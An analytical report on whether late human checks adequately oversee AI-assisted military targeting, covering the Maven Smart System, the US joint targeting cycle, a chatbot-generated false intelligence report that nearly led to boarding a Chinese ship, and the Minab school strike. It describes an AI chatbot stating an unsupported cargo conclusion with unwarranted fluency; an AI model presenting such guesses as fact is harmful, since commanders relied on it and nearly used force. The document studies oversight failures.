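# Human Oversight of AI-Assisted Targeting: Whether Late Human Checks Are Adequate Safeguards

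## How a target is chosen, approved and struck

AI-assisted targeting is the use of artificial intelligence to find, rank or describe possible military targets, or to plan strikes on them, while a person formally decides. Armed forces that use it tend to present the person's decision as the safeguard. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, wrote in a March 2026 post during the war with Iran that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, 2026). But the final decision follows a long chain of earlier ones, which produced most of what the person knows about the target.

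The software is a decision-support system, meaning that it informs or recommends a human decision and does not itself apply force. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. The American air-defence systems Patriot and Aegis have had such a mode since the 1980s. Once operators switch it on, the system fires at incoming missiles and aircraft automatically. The distinction depends on what triggers the force and has little to do with how much the software influences the outcome, so a system that supplies every fact a commander sees can still count as decision support.

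Military writers describe the human role in terms of a "loop", the repeated sequence of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before it happens. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. "Over the loop" is used less consistently, but it generally means that a person sets goals and limits beforehand and reviews results, without following individual actions. Forces that use decision-support systems for strikes normally claim to keep a human in the loop, but that person may know a great deal about the target or almost nothing.

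### The Maven Smart System

The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, the US military's main targeting software. CSIS, a Washington think tank, traces it in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* to Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google left the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over as the main industry partner. The present system collects intelligence from many sources (179 in the Middle East command's version in 2024), lays it over a map, and lets a user go from detecting an object to ordering a strike on it without changing screens. The Pentagon's AI chief said it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (reported in Croxton 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

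Maven's use has spread beyond specialists. A Pentagon official told a conference that it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In October, the Marine Corps opened it to all of its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

The usual evidence for Maven's value comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), which studied exercises by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. About 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This is a striking gain in efficiency, but it doesn't measure how often the targets were the right ones. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of analytical rigor, though the figures CSIS gives concern speed and staffing.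 *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early American use of the technology in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm to civilians.

### A planned target, from first intelligence to damage assessment

US forces choose targets through the joint targeting cycle, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) sets out in six phases: the commander's objectives, target development, capabilities analysis, the commander's decision, mission planning and execution, and combat assessment. The phases overlap and repeat. The cycle is used for both deliberate targeting, which covers targets that planners know about in advance and can schedule, and dynamic targeting, which covers targets that appear, or become urgent, too late for the current plan.

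The typical planned target is a building. Suppose analysts believe one on the edge of an army base holds munitions. Before anyone considers it, the commander has set priorities, defined criteria for identifying targets, and said who may validate targets on the commander's behalf.

Analysts then work down from the enemy's supply system to its munitions stores, to a particular building, and to the part of that building that must be destroyed to stop it working. Image recognition helps most at this stage. Computer-vision models search satellite and drone imagery and draw a yellow box around whatever they classify as a possible target. Maven displays the result alongside radar, intercepted signals and documents, and an analyst confirms or rejects the label. The analyst can see the image itself, older images of the same place and conflicting reports, which is more than almost anyone later in the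 process can see. But confirming the label only requires judging what is in the box, so an analyst can correctly agree that it contains a truck without asking whether the building behind it is still a warehouse.

The building also needs an entry in the target database, the official store from which staff draw strike lists. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016), only accounts with the right "responsible producer" code can create, update or delete entries in the controlled part of that database. Other analysts with more limited permissions can propose a new record or file a change request, which a responsible producer then reviews. The arrangement keeps careless edits out. It also means that an analyst who notices that the warehouse has become something else cannot simply correct the entry. Someone with the code has to act on the request. (An outdated description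 of this general sort appears to lie behind the US strike on a school at Minab, Iran, in February 2026.)

Staff build an electronic target folder around the entry, with linked pages of intelligence, planning data and legal information. A certified analyst measures the aimpoint, the exact three-dimensional coordinate the weapon should hit. This coordinate can be accurate to the metre even if the description of the building is wrong.

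Next, intelligence agencies outside the command may vet the target by checking whether the building is really used as the target folder describes. Vetting is optional, and the agencies' findings do not bind the commander. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reserve vetting for targets that the commander thinks carry a high risk of mischaracterization, or that may have both civilian and military uses, on the ground that vetting everything would overwhelm the agencies and leave too little capacity for the hard cases. That reasoning is sound, but somebody must already suspect a problem before the building gets a second opinion, so the errors that nobody suspects are the least likely to be vetted.

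A validation board or similar body then checks whether the target fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the force's own orders on when it may fire. If the target passes, it joins the joint target list, or a restricted list if conditions apply, such as a ban on cluster munitions. Staff keep a separate no-strike list of protected places such as schools and hospitals. In a note to NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9* (2016), Germany pointed out that some places are on the no-strike list for policy reasons, so attacking one is not always unlawful. For judging human checks, it matters more that a building may be missing from the list only because nobody has added it.

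Specialists called weaponeers now match the building with a munition. Maven's recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks the available aircraft or other strike assets, which the user can compare by time to strike, distance and fuel. Trained staff also estimate collateral damage, the expected harm to civilians and civilian property, for each weapon under consideration. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, includes these estimates among the tasks for which militaries use AI-enabled tools. The Joint Chiefs insist that no decision to strike may rest on a number alone, and cases above a set threshold go to the Secretary of Defense or the President. But the estimate is based on the target folder, so if the folder describes a classroom as a munitions store, the estimate can be too low.

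Military lawyers advise throughout the process. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes a sequence in which a lawyer tells the commander what the consequences of various strikes would be. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, cites reports that the Pentagon also uses AI to evaluate whether targeting is legal. The extent of that use is not public. Whether a person or an AI system does the legal review, it applies rules to facts supplied by other sources.

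The commander approves, rejects or modifies a draft list of targets ranked by priority. By this point staff have condensed each folder into a brief, and planners normally present a summary of the whole plan. So the commander sees the conclusions and only the doubts that remain after two rounds of shortening. The Joint Chiefs say intelligence agencies should have the chance to raise their concerns again before the decision, especially if a long time has passed since validation.

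Orders go out and units plan the mission. For artillery, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, Maven automatically sends the target data and the fire order to the unit once a person has approved them. This removes retyping, a known source of mistakes, but it may also remove a step at which somebody reread the data.

Between the order and the launch, staff are supposed to check that the target still matters to the plan and that its location is accurate. They also look for positive identification, which relies on observed characteristics such as what the object looks like or emits. The same find-and-confirm steps apply to planned and unplanned targets, but the Joint Chiefs write that for planned ones they "simply confirm, verify, and validate previous decisions", though the result may be a change or a cancellation. Allies differ on how much checking is required at this point. Under Italy's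 reservation to the NATO doctrine, fresh positive identification during the execution phase is always necessary only in dynamic targeting. People who launch a missile from far away may have little more than coordinates and a picture of a building that matches its description in the target folder.

After the strike, analysts assess the damage, the performance of the munition and any harm to civilians, and recommend whether to attack again. RUSI also lists this assessment among its AI-enabled tasks. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that the system can go through damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes. Damage assessment can correct the next strike only if the analysts ask what the building was as well as whether it was destroyed.

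### Three questions inside one approval

A commander who approves an attack on the warehouse has to answer three questions. The first is whether the building at these coordinates matches its description in the target folder. The second is whether the force may lawfully attack it, given what it is and who is nearby. The third is whether it is wise to attack today, since watching the building for another week might yield more intelligence, or its loss might no longer affect the enemy.

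The evidence on a target's identity is held by intelligence analysts, on lawfulness by commanders with legal advice, and on timing by the commander and the operations staff. Whether an attack is lawful depends on what the target is, so a lawyer can reason correctly from a false description and clear an attack on a school. A commander may also have thought hard about timing but taken the building's identity on trust, and the record will show the same approval as if the commander had examined everything.

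People make early checks while producing the intelligence or entering the target in a database. Late checks come after approval, or once an operation is ready, shortly before force is used. Several important reviews of a planned target fall in between.

| Check | Who makes it | What they can see | Main question | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI detection | Intelligence analyst | Imagery and other sources | Identity | Early |
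| Database entry or change | Responsible producer | Existing record, proposed change, intelligence behind it | Identity | Early |
| Vetting, if requested | Outside intelligence agencies | Target folder and their own intelligence | Identity | Early |
| Validation | Board, with legal advice | Folder, commander's guidance, rules | Lawfulness, fit with objectives | Between |
| Collateral damage estimate | Trained estimators | Aimpoint, weapon data, surroundings | Lawfulness | Between |
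| Approval of the list | Commander | Briefs and a summary of the plan | Wisdom | Between |
| Confirmation before launch | Operations staff, unit, crew | Orders, coordinates, any current sensor feed | Location, wisdom, sometimes identity | Late |
| Damage assessment | Analysts | Imagery and reports after the strike | Effect | Afterwards |

Most checks on a target's identity come early in the process. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco set out the standard 72-hour timetable for planned air strikes. Staff develop and nominate targets from about 60 to 36 hours before the day of the strike, match weapons and aircraft to them from 48 to 18 hours before, and write the orders between 18 and 12 hours before. But commands keep target databases in peacetime, so the entry for the warehouse may be years old when the 72 hours begin. Re-vetting, which means checking that an old entry is still correct before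 using it for a strike, is not one of the six phases, so it happens only if someone thinks to do it during one of them.

### Targets of opportunity

A mobile missile launcher that comes out of a tunnel will not stay in place for 72 hours, so dynamic targeting compresses the work into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Fixing the launcher means establishing its location and confirming what it is. In the "target" step, staff validate it against the law and the rules of engagement, estimate collateral damage, choose a weapon and obtain approval. The Joint Chiefs of Staff hold dynamic targeting to the same general standards of diligence, but accept that staff may know the target in less detail. One aircraft with both sensors and weapons can sometimes carry out every step, with a much shorter approval process.

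When a target was not already on file, nearly every check happens late. The questions of what it is, whether striking it is lawful and whether striking it is wise come up together, often before the same few people. "On-call" targets are a mixed case, because forces plan against them in advance but strike them through the dynamic steps when they appear. Outsiders can't easily tell how many people review a dynamic target in practice, or for how long, because the detailed American procedures, ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), have restricted distribution.

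*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, by the civilian-harm monitoring group Airwars, describes an invented case. Software intercepts a text message and translates it as saying that something is "launching soon". The analyst can see the original but does not speak the dialect, and the duty translator is away. Another program scores the sender seven out of ten for membership of the enemy force, based on contacts, social-media posts and movements. The analyst can see all of this evidence but can check hardly any of it, a distinction that the phrase "human in the loop" obscures. The case comes from a critic of the technology and, because it is fiction, can't show how often such things happen.

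The boundary between the two categories may also move. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco argue for using AI to shorten the 72-hour cycle, because commanders struggle to replace dozens of planned targets at a day or two's notice. If AI does shorten the cycle, the reviews in the middle of the table will move closer to the strike.

### What language models do in Maven

A large language model is a program that produces text using patterns in a very large body of writing. Maven got access to such models through a Palantir product, and the model in use when the Iran war began was Anthropic's Claude. According to CSIS, language models let users question the system in ordinary language, analyse uploaded documents, look for patterns across thousands of computer-vision detections, and develop possible courses of action. They also help staff apply the rules on sharing intelligence with allies. Part of this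 account rests on unpublished Palantir documents and on company demonstrations, one of which showed planned capabilities, so it is better evidence of what the software offers than of how officers used it in the war. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list the automatic drafting of situation updates, mission reports and orders among the functions of decision-support systems generally.

Sources disagree on whether language models pick targets. Defense One describes Claude as an add-on, something like a sophisticated interface, that helps other components work together and does not directly recommend targets. It adds that much of Maven is older than any large language model. Klare writes that commanders can use the combined system to generate lists of targets and rank them by strategic importance. According to The Decoder's summary, The Washington Post reported that the system suggested hundreds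 of targets in Iran, gave coordinates and ranked the targets by priority. The Post's description of Maven's role in targeting came from three people familiar with the system, according to a reprint in The News International.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Klare and the Post describe what Maven does with Claude inside it, while Defense One describes Claude's part. Older components may well have found and ranked the targets while Claude answered questions about them. The distinction probably matters less to the person reviewing a target than the argument over it suggests, because a model that summarises a target folder affects which facts the reviewer reads, even if it never recommends a strike.

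In 2026 the Pentagon ordered its suppliers to remove Claude, after Anthropic refused to drop contract terms against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to provide models on classified networks, but CSIS could not establish which of them, if any, would replace Claude in Maven. The public accounts do not show that any particular sentence, ranking or coordinate from a language model entered the folder of a target that US forces then struck. RUSI found it unclear how much human oversight there was of the AI functions used in Iran.

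## How a false AI-assisted report reached the point of action

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because an intelligence report wrongly described its cargo as components of a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had produced the report with an AI chatbot. Officials discovered the mistake shortly before the boarding and cancelled it. This is probably the clearest public case of a chatbot's error nearly leading to the use of force, and in this case a late human check succeeded.

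Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. All four of their unnamed sources described plans to intercept the ship. According to the passages of CNN's text in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), two of the four said that armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two and one other source said that military planes were in the air. Only one source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

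US Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN, according to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to AFP, the news agency whose story The Straits Times published as *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The account therefore depends on four people whose positions and motives readers can't assess. The outline is credible because they agree on it, but the finer details need more caution.

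Other outlets based their versions on CNN's, so they don't independently confirm it, and some changed the story slightly. For example, Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) credits all four sources with the details about boarding teams and aircraft. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a special operations analyst with discovering that AI had generated the report, whereas CNN credits unnamed officials. People tend to lose track of attribution when they rewrite each other's work, and something similar but more serious happened to the intelligence on the ship.

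### From a cargo manifest to a finished report

The mistake started with the ship's manifest, the list of what it carries. The analyst, who worked for Special Operations Command, which oversees US commando forces, entered information about the manifest from the command's Pacific branch into a chatbot. According to Ynet, the chatbot combined this with open-source information and with classified signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, from government databases. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times, instead describes the analyst using the chatbot as a tool to combine the material. If the software retrieved the classified material by itself, the analyst may never have read the intercepts behind the answer.

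CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. Direct access to classified databases would suggest a government system, but that kind of system might not have been more reliable. A former senior US official cited by Ynet said that internal government tools are not necessarily fundamentally different from commercial ones.

The inputs were not equally reliable. A manifest records what the shipper declared, which may be untrue. A web page may be out of date, and an intercepted message may concern another ship. An analyst who reads each source separately may notice that the alarming part of the case depends on the weakest one. A chatbot can merge them into one smooth paragraph, which makes that dependence hard to see. The missing early check was to go back to the manifest and the intercepts and confirm what each contained. Nothing in the published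 accounts suggests that anyone did this before the report circulated.

The chatbot then concluded that the cargo was nuclear. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* calls this a hallucination, meaning that the software made it up. CNN says more cautiously that the chatbot "inaccurately identified the material". These would be different kinds of error, and different checks would catch them. Someone could expose an invention by looking for support in the sources and finding none. A bad inference from true facts is harder to catch. Suppose the manifest listed vacuum pumps, which have ordinary industrial uses but can also be used to enrich uranium. Every fact in the chatbot's answer might then be correct, and it would take a specialist to see that the conclusion did not follow. CNN did not find out what the cargo was or where the ship was going,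 so outsiders can't tell how plausible the conclusion looked at the time.

The early check missing at this step was independent confirmation from a weapons specialist or a separate source on the cargo. In Feng's article, Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, calls for keeping the traditional intelligence discipline of checking information against multiple sources. Chatbots make it easier to believe mistakenly that this has been done. An answer that draws on a manifest, a website and an intercept looks like three sources in agreement, even if two of them contain nothing about the cargo.

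The analyst then turned the chatbot's answer into a report for other people to use. Readers of such a report need to know where its central claim came from, how confident the writer is in it, and whether a person or a program drew the conclusion. Officials learned of the AI's role only when they dug into the report, so the report can't have made that role obvious. Nobody has disclosed whether it stated a confidence level. The chatbot may have given no sign of doubt, since these programs often phrase guesses as fluently as well-supported facts, or it may have given a caveat that was lost in the rewriting. Either way, commanders treated the claim as accurate, according to The Maritime Executive. A rule requiring the writer to name the source and confidence level for each main claim might have stopped the process here, because the analyst would have had to look for a supporting source and would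 not have found one.

Schuler notes that the Pentagon's responsible-AI principles require military AI to be traceable, reliable and governable, and its users to exercise appropriate judgment. Applying these principles requires procedures, but CNN found no single standard for verifying what AI produces. Different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different systems and safety procedures.

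Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, put the case to Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution and began her career as a US Air Force intelligence officer. She found it all too believable. "Before AI, we always had bad intel officers," she said. She described a bad officer as one who doesn't tell colleagues how uncertain the data's origin is, and may never have asked about it. She thinks AI makes it much easier to feel confident in an assessment while seeing much less of where its data came from.

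Schneider knows this kind of work, but she was commenting on a press report and had no inside knowledge of the incident. Her comparison therefore supports the story's plausibility more than any of its details. It also suggests that the old remedies for careless analysis, such as naming sources and stating doubts, would have worked here, though I expect they would work less well when it comes to follow-up questions.

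An analyst who took a conclusion from a chatbot may be unable to point to the source of an error, whereas a careless analyst can usually name the message or photograph they misread. The chatbot can be asked to explain its conclusion, but the explanation is also generated text and may not match how the chatbot reached that conclusion.

The analyst used AI a second time to put the finding into the standard format of an intelligence report, then circulated it. Ynet describes this as the kind of document that military decision-makers are used to treating as reliable. They normally have some reason to, because filling in a standard report by hand takes training and effort, so a finished one is weak evidence that someone competent has worked through the material. A language model can produce the same document from any text, so the format no longer provides that evidence. No reviewer compared the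 draft with its sources before release. A reviewer who read only the finished report would probably have accepted it, as its later readers did.

Keating calls the episode an apparent textbook example of automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability warrants. That description fits the analyst, as far as outsiders can tell. It fits the commanders less well, because they relied too much on a document apparently without knowing that an automated system was involved. Training them to distrust AI output would not have helped unless they could tell from the document that they were reading it.

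More people are likely to be in the analyst's position soon. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy aims to give all three million of the department's troops and civilian staff access to leading AI models, whatever the classification level of their work, according to a memo reported by CNN and quoted in The Jerusalem Post. Hegseth also promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers", and people in a hurry tend to see a second reader's signature before release as one.

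### Why the boarding did not happen

Once planning began, the operation was based on the claim about the cargo. The planners had to work out where the ship was, how to get a team aboard and what resistance to expect, and none of those tasks required them to ask again what was in the hold. The usual confirmation before a strike would not have helped much either, because an aircrew can positively identify the right ship without learning anything about its cargo. The officials who caught the error went back to the underlying intelligence, in effect doing at the last moment the check that had been missed earlier.

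Defenders of late checks can fairly count this as a success. Officials checked the basis for a polished report, found that its main claim was false and stopped an operation that was already moving ahead. The Maritime Executive reports that the ship continued its voyage and that the mistake, because officials caught it in time, was "merely a misuse of resources". This is evidence against the view that people late in the process can only rubber-stamp what reaches them.

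There is also a reasonable argument for checking at this stage. Most intelligence reports presumably never lead to an operation, and tracing every claim in all of them would take an enormous amount of work. Waiting until a report is about to have serious consequences concentrates the effort where a mistake would do the most harm. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reason similarly when they reserve outside vetting for high-risk targets.

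The argument holds only if the closer look reliably happens, and nothing in the reporting shows that a rule required it here. Keating points out that CNN does not explain how officials discovered the error. If a routine review before every boarding caught it, the next false report would probably get the same scrutiny. But the discovery may instead have depended on who was on duty, if one officer happened to find the claim odd and asked to see the evidence.

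The circumstantial evidence weakly suggests that the mistake was caught by luck. The order of events in CNN's account suggests that the planes were already in the air when officials began to look, which would be late for a mandatory check of sources. However, commanders sometimes launch aircraft to keep an option open while they are still deciding. The lack of a common standard for verifying AI output also suggests luck. The Maritime Executive reports that CNN's sources said comparable errors had happened before, but it gives no details of the errors or who caught them. This case became known as a near miss because somebody noticed the mistake, so it is weak evidence of how often such checks succeed.

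Still, "luck" may be too strong a word. Boarding a Chinese ship in the middle of a war is obviously dangerous, and it would be surprising if nobody senior had asked how good the intelligence was. If someone did ask, the protection came from the operation's obvious danger. A warehouse on a long list of planned targets would not cause the same concern, though its description could be just as wrong.

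A boarding also differs from a strike because, if the check fails, the boarding team can still open the containers, so it would eventually have discovered that the report was false. The danger lay in what the ship's crew or the Chinese government might have done before then. Shen Yi, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, told the Global Times that the two countries need mechanisms to stop technological failures from growing into security crises, and that these need not involve sharing military models or sensitive data (Feng's article quotes Chinese analysts but no government official). Such mechanisms could limit the damage from a mistaken boarding, but they would not help the people inside a wrongly described building that a missile has already hit.

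## How a correction failed to reach the commanders at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in the south-east of the country, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. US targeting records still described the building as part of the neighbouring naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. That description had been correct until about ten years before the strike, when new walls separated the building from the base. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019, but nobody corrected the official target database.

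The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so the American account comes mostly from unnamed officials. They agree that the record was old, but agree less about who could have known and whether AI contributed.

### The strike and the count of the dead

The strike happened on a Saturday, a school day in Iran. The Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* reports that bombs began falling on Tehran at around 9:40 and that the school's staff then phoned parents to collect their children. State media announced the closure of all schools at 10:15. The provincial governor put the strike at about 10:45, but a father told The Washington Post (*Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, 2026) that he reached the school at about 11:20 and was waiting at the door when it was hit. In an account collected by Airwars (2026), a surviving teacher remembered the first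 missile hitting at around 11:16. The later time fits better with the first social-media reports, which appeared shortly after 11:30.

Most accounts describe two Tomahawks, the US Navy's long-range cruise missiles, though some mention three impacts. As far as outsiders can tell, the missiles hit where they were aimed, but the description attached to the coordinates was false. Amnesty International's *USA/Iran* (2026) describes direct hits by guided weapons on the school and on 12 structures in the Guard's compound. According to Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), a UN fact-finding mission also concluded that US forces had aimed at the school building itself.

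Published death tolls range from 152 to 182.

| Source | Dead | Children among them | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian officials, early March | At least 175 | "Most" | Early statements |
| Iranian state media | 168 | More than 100 | Early count |
| Prosecutor of Minab, April | 156 | 120 pupils | Forensic identification, burial permits |
| Airwars, October | At least 157 | 123 | Names matched in open sources |

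The early figures are higher mainly because the explosions left so many bodies in pieces. An Iranian parliamentary spokesman said about 40 percent could not be identified at first, and some families recognised a child only by a sock or a pencil case. The prosecutor later cut the official figure from 168 to 156. The lower number is more credible because Iran's government had used "168" heavily in its propaganda and had no obvious reason to reduce it.

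The prosecutor's count of 156 includes a teacher's unborn child. Airwars counts people it can identify from non-government sources, and its upper estimate is still 168. A paragraph further down its record keeps an older minimum of 152. Several news reports give 168 children plus 14 teachers, which would make 182 dead. The 168 is probably a figure for all the dead, misreported as the number of children.

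### From naval building to school

Satellite images date the building's separation from the base fairly well. Images examined by The New York Times (2026) show that a fence went up between 2013 and 2016. Over time, watchtowers near the building disappeared, three public entrances opened, a sports field appeared on the asphalt, and someone painted the walls blue and pink. The Washington Post dates the new wall to 2015 and the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016.

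The school kept some connection to the Guard. It was one of more than 30 schools of the same name set up for the children of families tied to the Guard or other state institutions, though local children also attended. An analyst could have found real evidence linking the building to the Guard even after it had stopped being a military facility. That evidence would not have made the school a legitimate target, but it might have made the old entry seem correct.

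A person familiar with the process told The Washington Post that either Central Command's own intelligence staff or the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's main producer of military intelligence, was probably responsible for keeping this building's entry current, but could not say which. Iran's navy had also been a low priority for the DIA, which concentrated on Iranian missiles and on China and North Korea, according to The New York Times. Analysts had little reason to revisit a minor naval building while the two countries were at peace.

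### A discovery that stayed in another system

In 2019 an analyst saw that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool that was not linked to the official target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays this account from the Los Angeles Times. A US official separately told the Associated Press that one analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) summarises CNN's version, in which a surveillance tool picked up the changes. These accounts probably describe the same event.

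The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. An automated replacement is years late, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported long-standing defects in 2020. So an analyst could do the hard part, noticing that a naval building had become a school, without changing anything a target planner would read. Nobody has disclosed whether the analyst filed a formal change request. If the analyst did, the failure also involved whoever received it.

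Staff reviewed the building several times after that without changing the entry. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that the imagery behind the target was seven years old. If that is right, the age of the imagery can't be the whole explanation, because a picture from 2019 should already have shown a school. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation in which a 2018 satellite image shows bright walls, a football pitch and playground markings. Someone may have had an adequate picture and used it only to confirm that the building was still standing.

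A better late check might not have found what the analyst knew. A reviewer who reread the target folder shortly before launch would have found a consistent military description with no sign of disagreement. Tracing a claim back to its original sources exposed the false report about the Chinese ship, but it might not have helped at Minab. The original intelligence there supported the entry, because the building had been part of the base when someone first recorded it.

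The reviewer would have needed information from outside the file. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, notes that an internet search could have revealed the school, and that Reuters found it by scanning Iranian business listings. A late check of that kind could well have worked, but the reviewer would have had to rediscover under time pressure what the analyst found in 2019, and search the same way for every old entry on the list. The military already had the information about the school in another system.

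### Warnings that commanders bypassed

CNN reported in July 2026 that senior officers had been warned before the war that the intelligence on Iranian targets was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". *US Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings' on School Massacre* (Reed, 2026) attributes this to three sources. The New Arab describes the warnings as alerts built into the software that staff use to develop targets. Analysts could not update everything in time, and the target entries went onto a strike list anyway.

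Two of the sources said commanders went ahead for "expediency" because they did not want to delay the target lists at the start of the war. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* that the sources also believed the decision had contributed directly to the strike on the school. None of the commanders has publicly explained the decision, so this account of their motive relies on two anonymous sources.

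How badly the decision reflects on those who made it depends a great deal on what the warnings contained. According to published descriptions, the warnings concerned the age of the intelligence and did not mention a school. An officer who dismissed an alert reading "children attend this building" would have behaved far worse than one who dismissed a notice that an entry was due for review. If nearly every Iranian target carried the same notice, no one could have used it to identify which entries were wrong. Most old descriptions of naval bases are presumably still correct, and holding back every target with an old description would have made the opening attack much smaller.

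One weakness of this defence is that the United States chose the day the war began, and the targets were fixed buildings that would still be there a week later. Planners could have struck the re-vetted targets first and left the doubtful ones for later. Adil Haque, a law professor at Rutgers whom Reed quotes, called it "inexcusable" to go ahead on intelligence that was in many cases more than a decade old. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once ran Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. It is hard to say how long a delay the commanders avoided without knowing how many entries carried warnings and how long re-vetting them would have taken.

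Another late warning would probably not have saved the school. Commanders with the authority to act had already received warnings close to the time of the attack and set them aside because they wanted to begin on time. A late check could have helped here only if unverified entries had been kept off the strike list until someone re-vetted them. The reviewer would also have needed a recent image or the 2019 note, and enough time to use it.

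### The last look

A former senior defence official told The Washington Post that a three-star commander usually approves this kind of target, though the decision can go higher. The public record does not show who approved the school as a target.

There should have been another opportunity to check the targets between the approval and the launch. Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, say that human reviewers would have checked 24 to 48 hours before the strike that the targets were legitimate. If something had seemed odd, the reviewers would normally have asked for computer-vision software to compare new and old satellite images pixel by pixel. The sources were describing common practice and may not have been involved, and none of them could say whether anyone requested such a comparison for Minab.

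It is also unclear whether Central Command asked outside agencies to vet the target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this step would be unthinkable for strikes on the first day of a campaign. The command did review its targets before the war, so either nobody looked at a recent image of the building, or somebody did and still thought it was military.

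Commercial buyers, at least, could get a recent image of the school. Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) includes one from 1 December 2025, three months before the strike, that shows people in front of a walled-off school with fresh paint on its grounds and walls. Albergotti calls the changes in the imagery "subtle", but the UN mission found the school "clearly identifiable", as quoted in Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026).

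They may both be partly right. New walls and gates prove little by themselves, and Amnesty found that the Guard had also been adding them elsewhere in the compound. The sports field and painted walls were much stronger evidence, but only to a reviewer who was asking what the building was for.

The Americans also seem not to have had a clear idea of the building's purpose. One person told The Washington Post that it was on file as a factory. A second mentioned an arms depot in the same area, and a third said there was "some confusion" at first about why the building was on the target list. The Decoder describes it as a naval facility. Some of these people may have been misinformed, but a reviewer who had to write one sentence about what happened inside the building, and cite a recent source, might have struggled.

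A better late check would have had its best chance of working at this point. Someone trained to read the images could probably have caught the error in a few minutes by comparing a recent one with an older one. Live surveillance of the site that morning might also have shown parents arriving to collect their children. The published accounts don't mention any, but they also don't establish that it was possible for a missile strike planned in advance, on a day with so many other strikes.

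A very similar mistake happened in 1999, when the CIA mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The American air strike on it killed three people. Military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site, according to The New York Times. The CIA's director later told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his workforce was "spread thin". At Minab, officers at Central Command were responsible for checking the information they received from the DIA, and were expected to update its older data with newer satellite imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. When several organisations are each supposed to verify a target, they can all easily assume that another has done it.

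### Fewer people looking for civilians

Most of the Pentagon staff whose job was to ask whether civilians might be in a target were gone by the time the war began. Congress had directed the Pentagon in 2022 to create a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, but Hegseth sharply reduced it after he became Defense Secretary. Wes Bryant, who led its civilian harm assessments, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped the office from updating the no-strike lists. He said people at the Pentagon already knew the lists were out of date.

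According to Erfan's summary of Bloomberg's investigation, the department cut its civilian-harm staff by about 90 percent, leaving fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team went from ten to one, and no civilian-harm specialist reviewed the Minab site before the strike. NPR (2026) had also reported, citing a US official, that only one such staffer remained at Central Command.

NPR's reporter said that nobody could show a direct link between the cuts and the strike, although one former Pentagon official told the Associated Press that the bombing followed naturally from the cuts. The database problem was older than the cuts. The analyst's note was already in the wrong system in 2019, three years before Congress asked for the centre, and the specialists had not corrected the entry while they were there.

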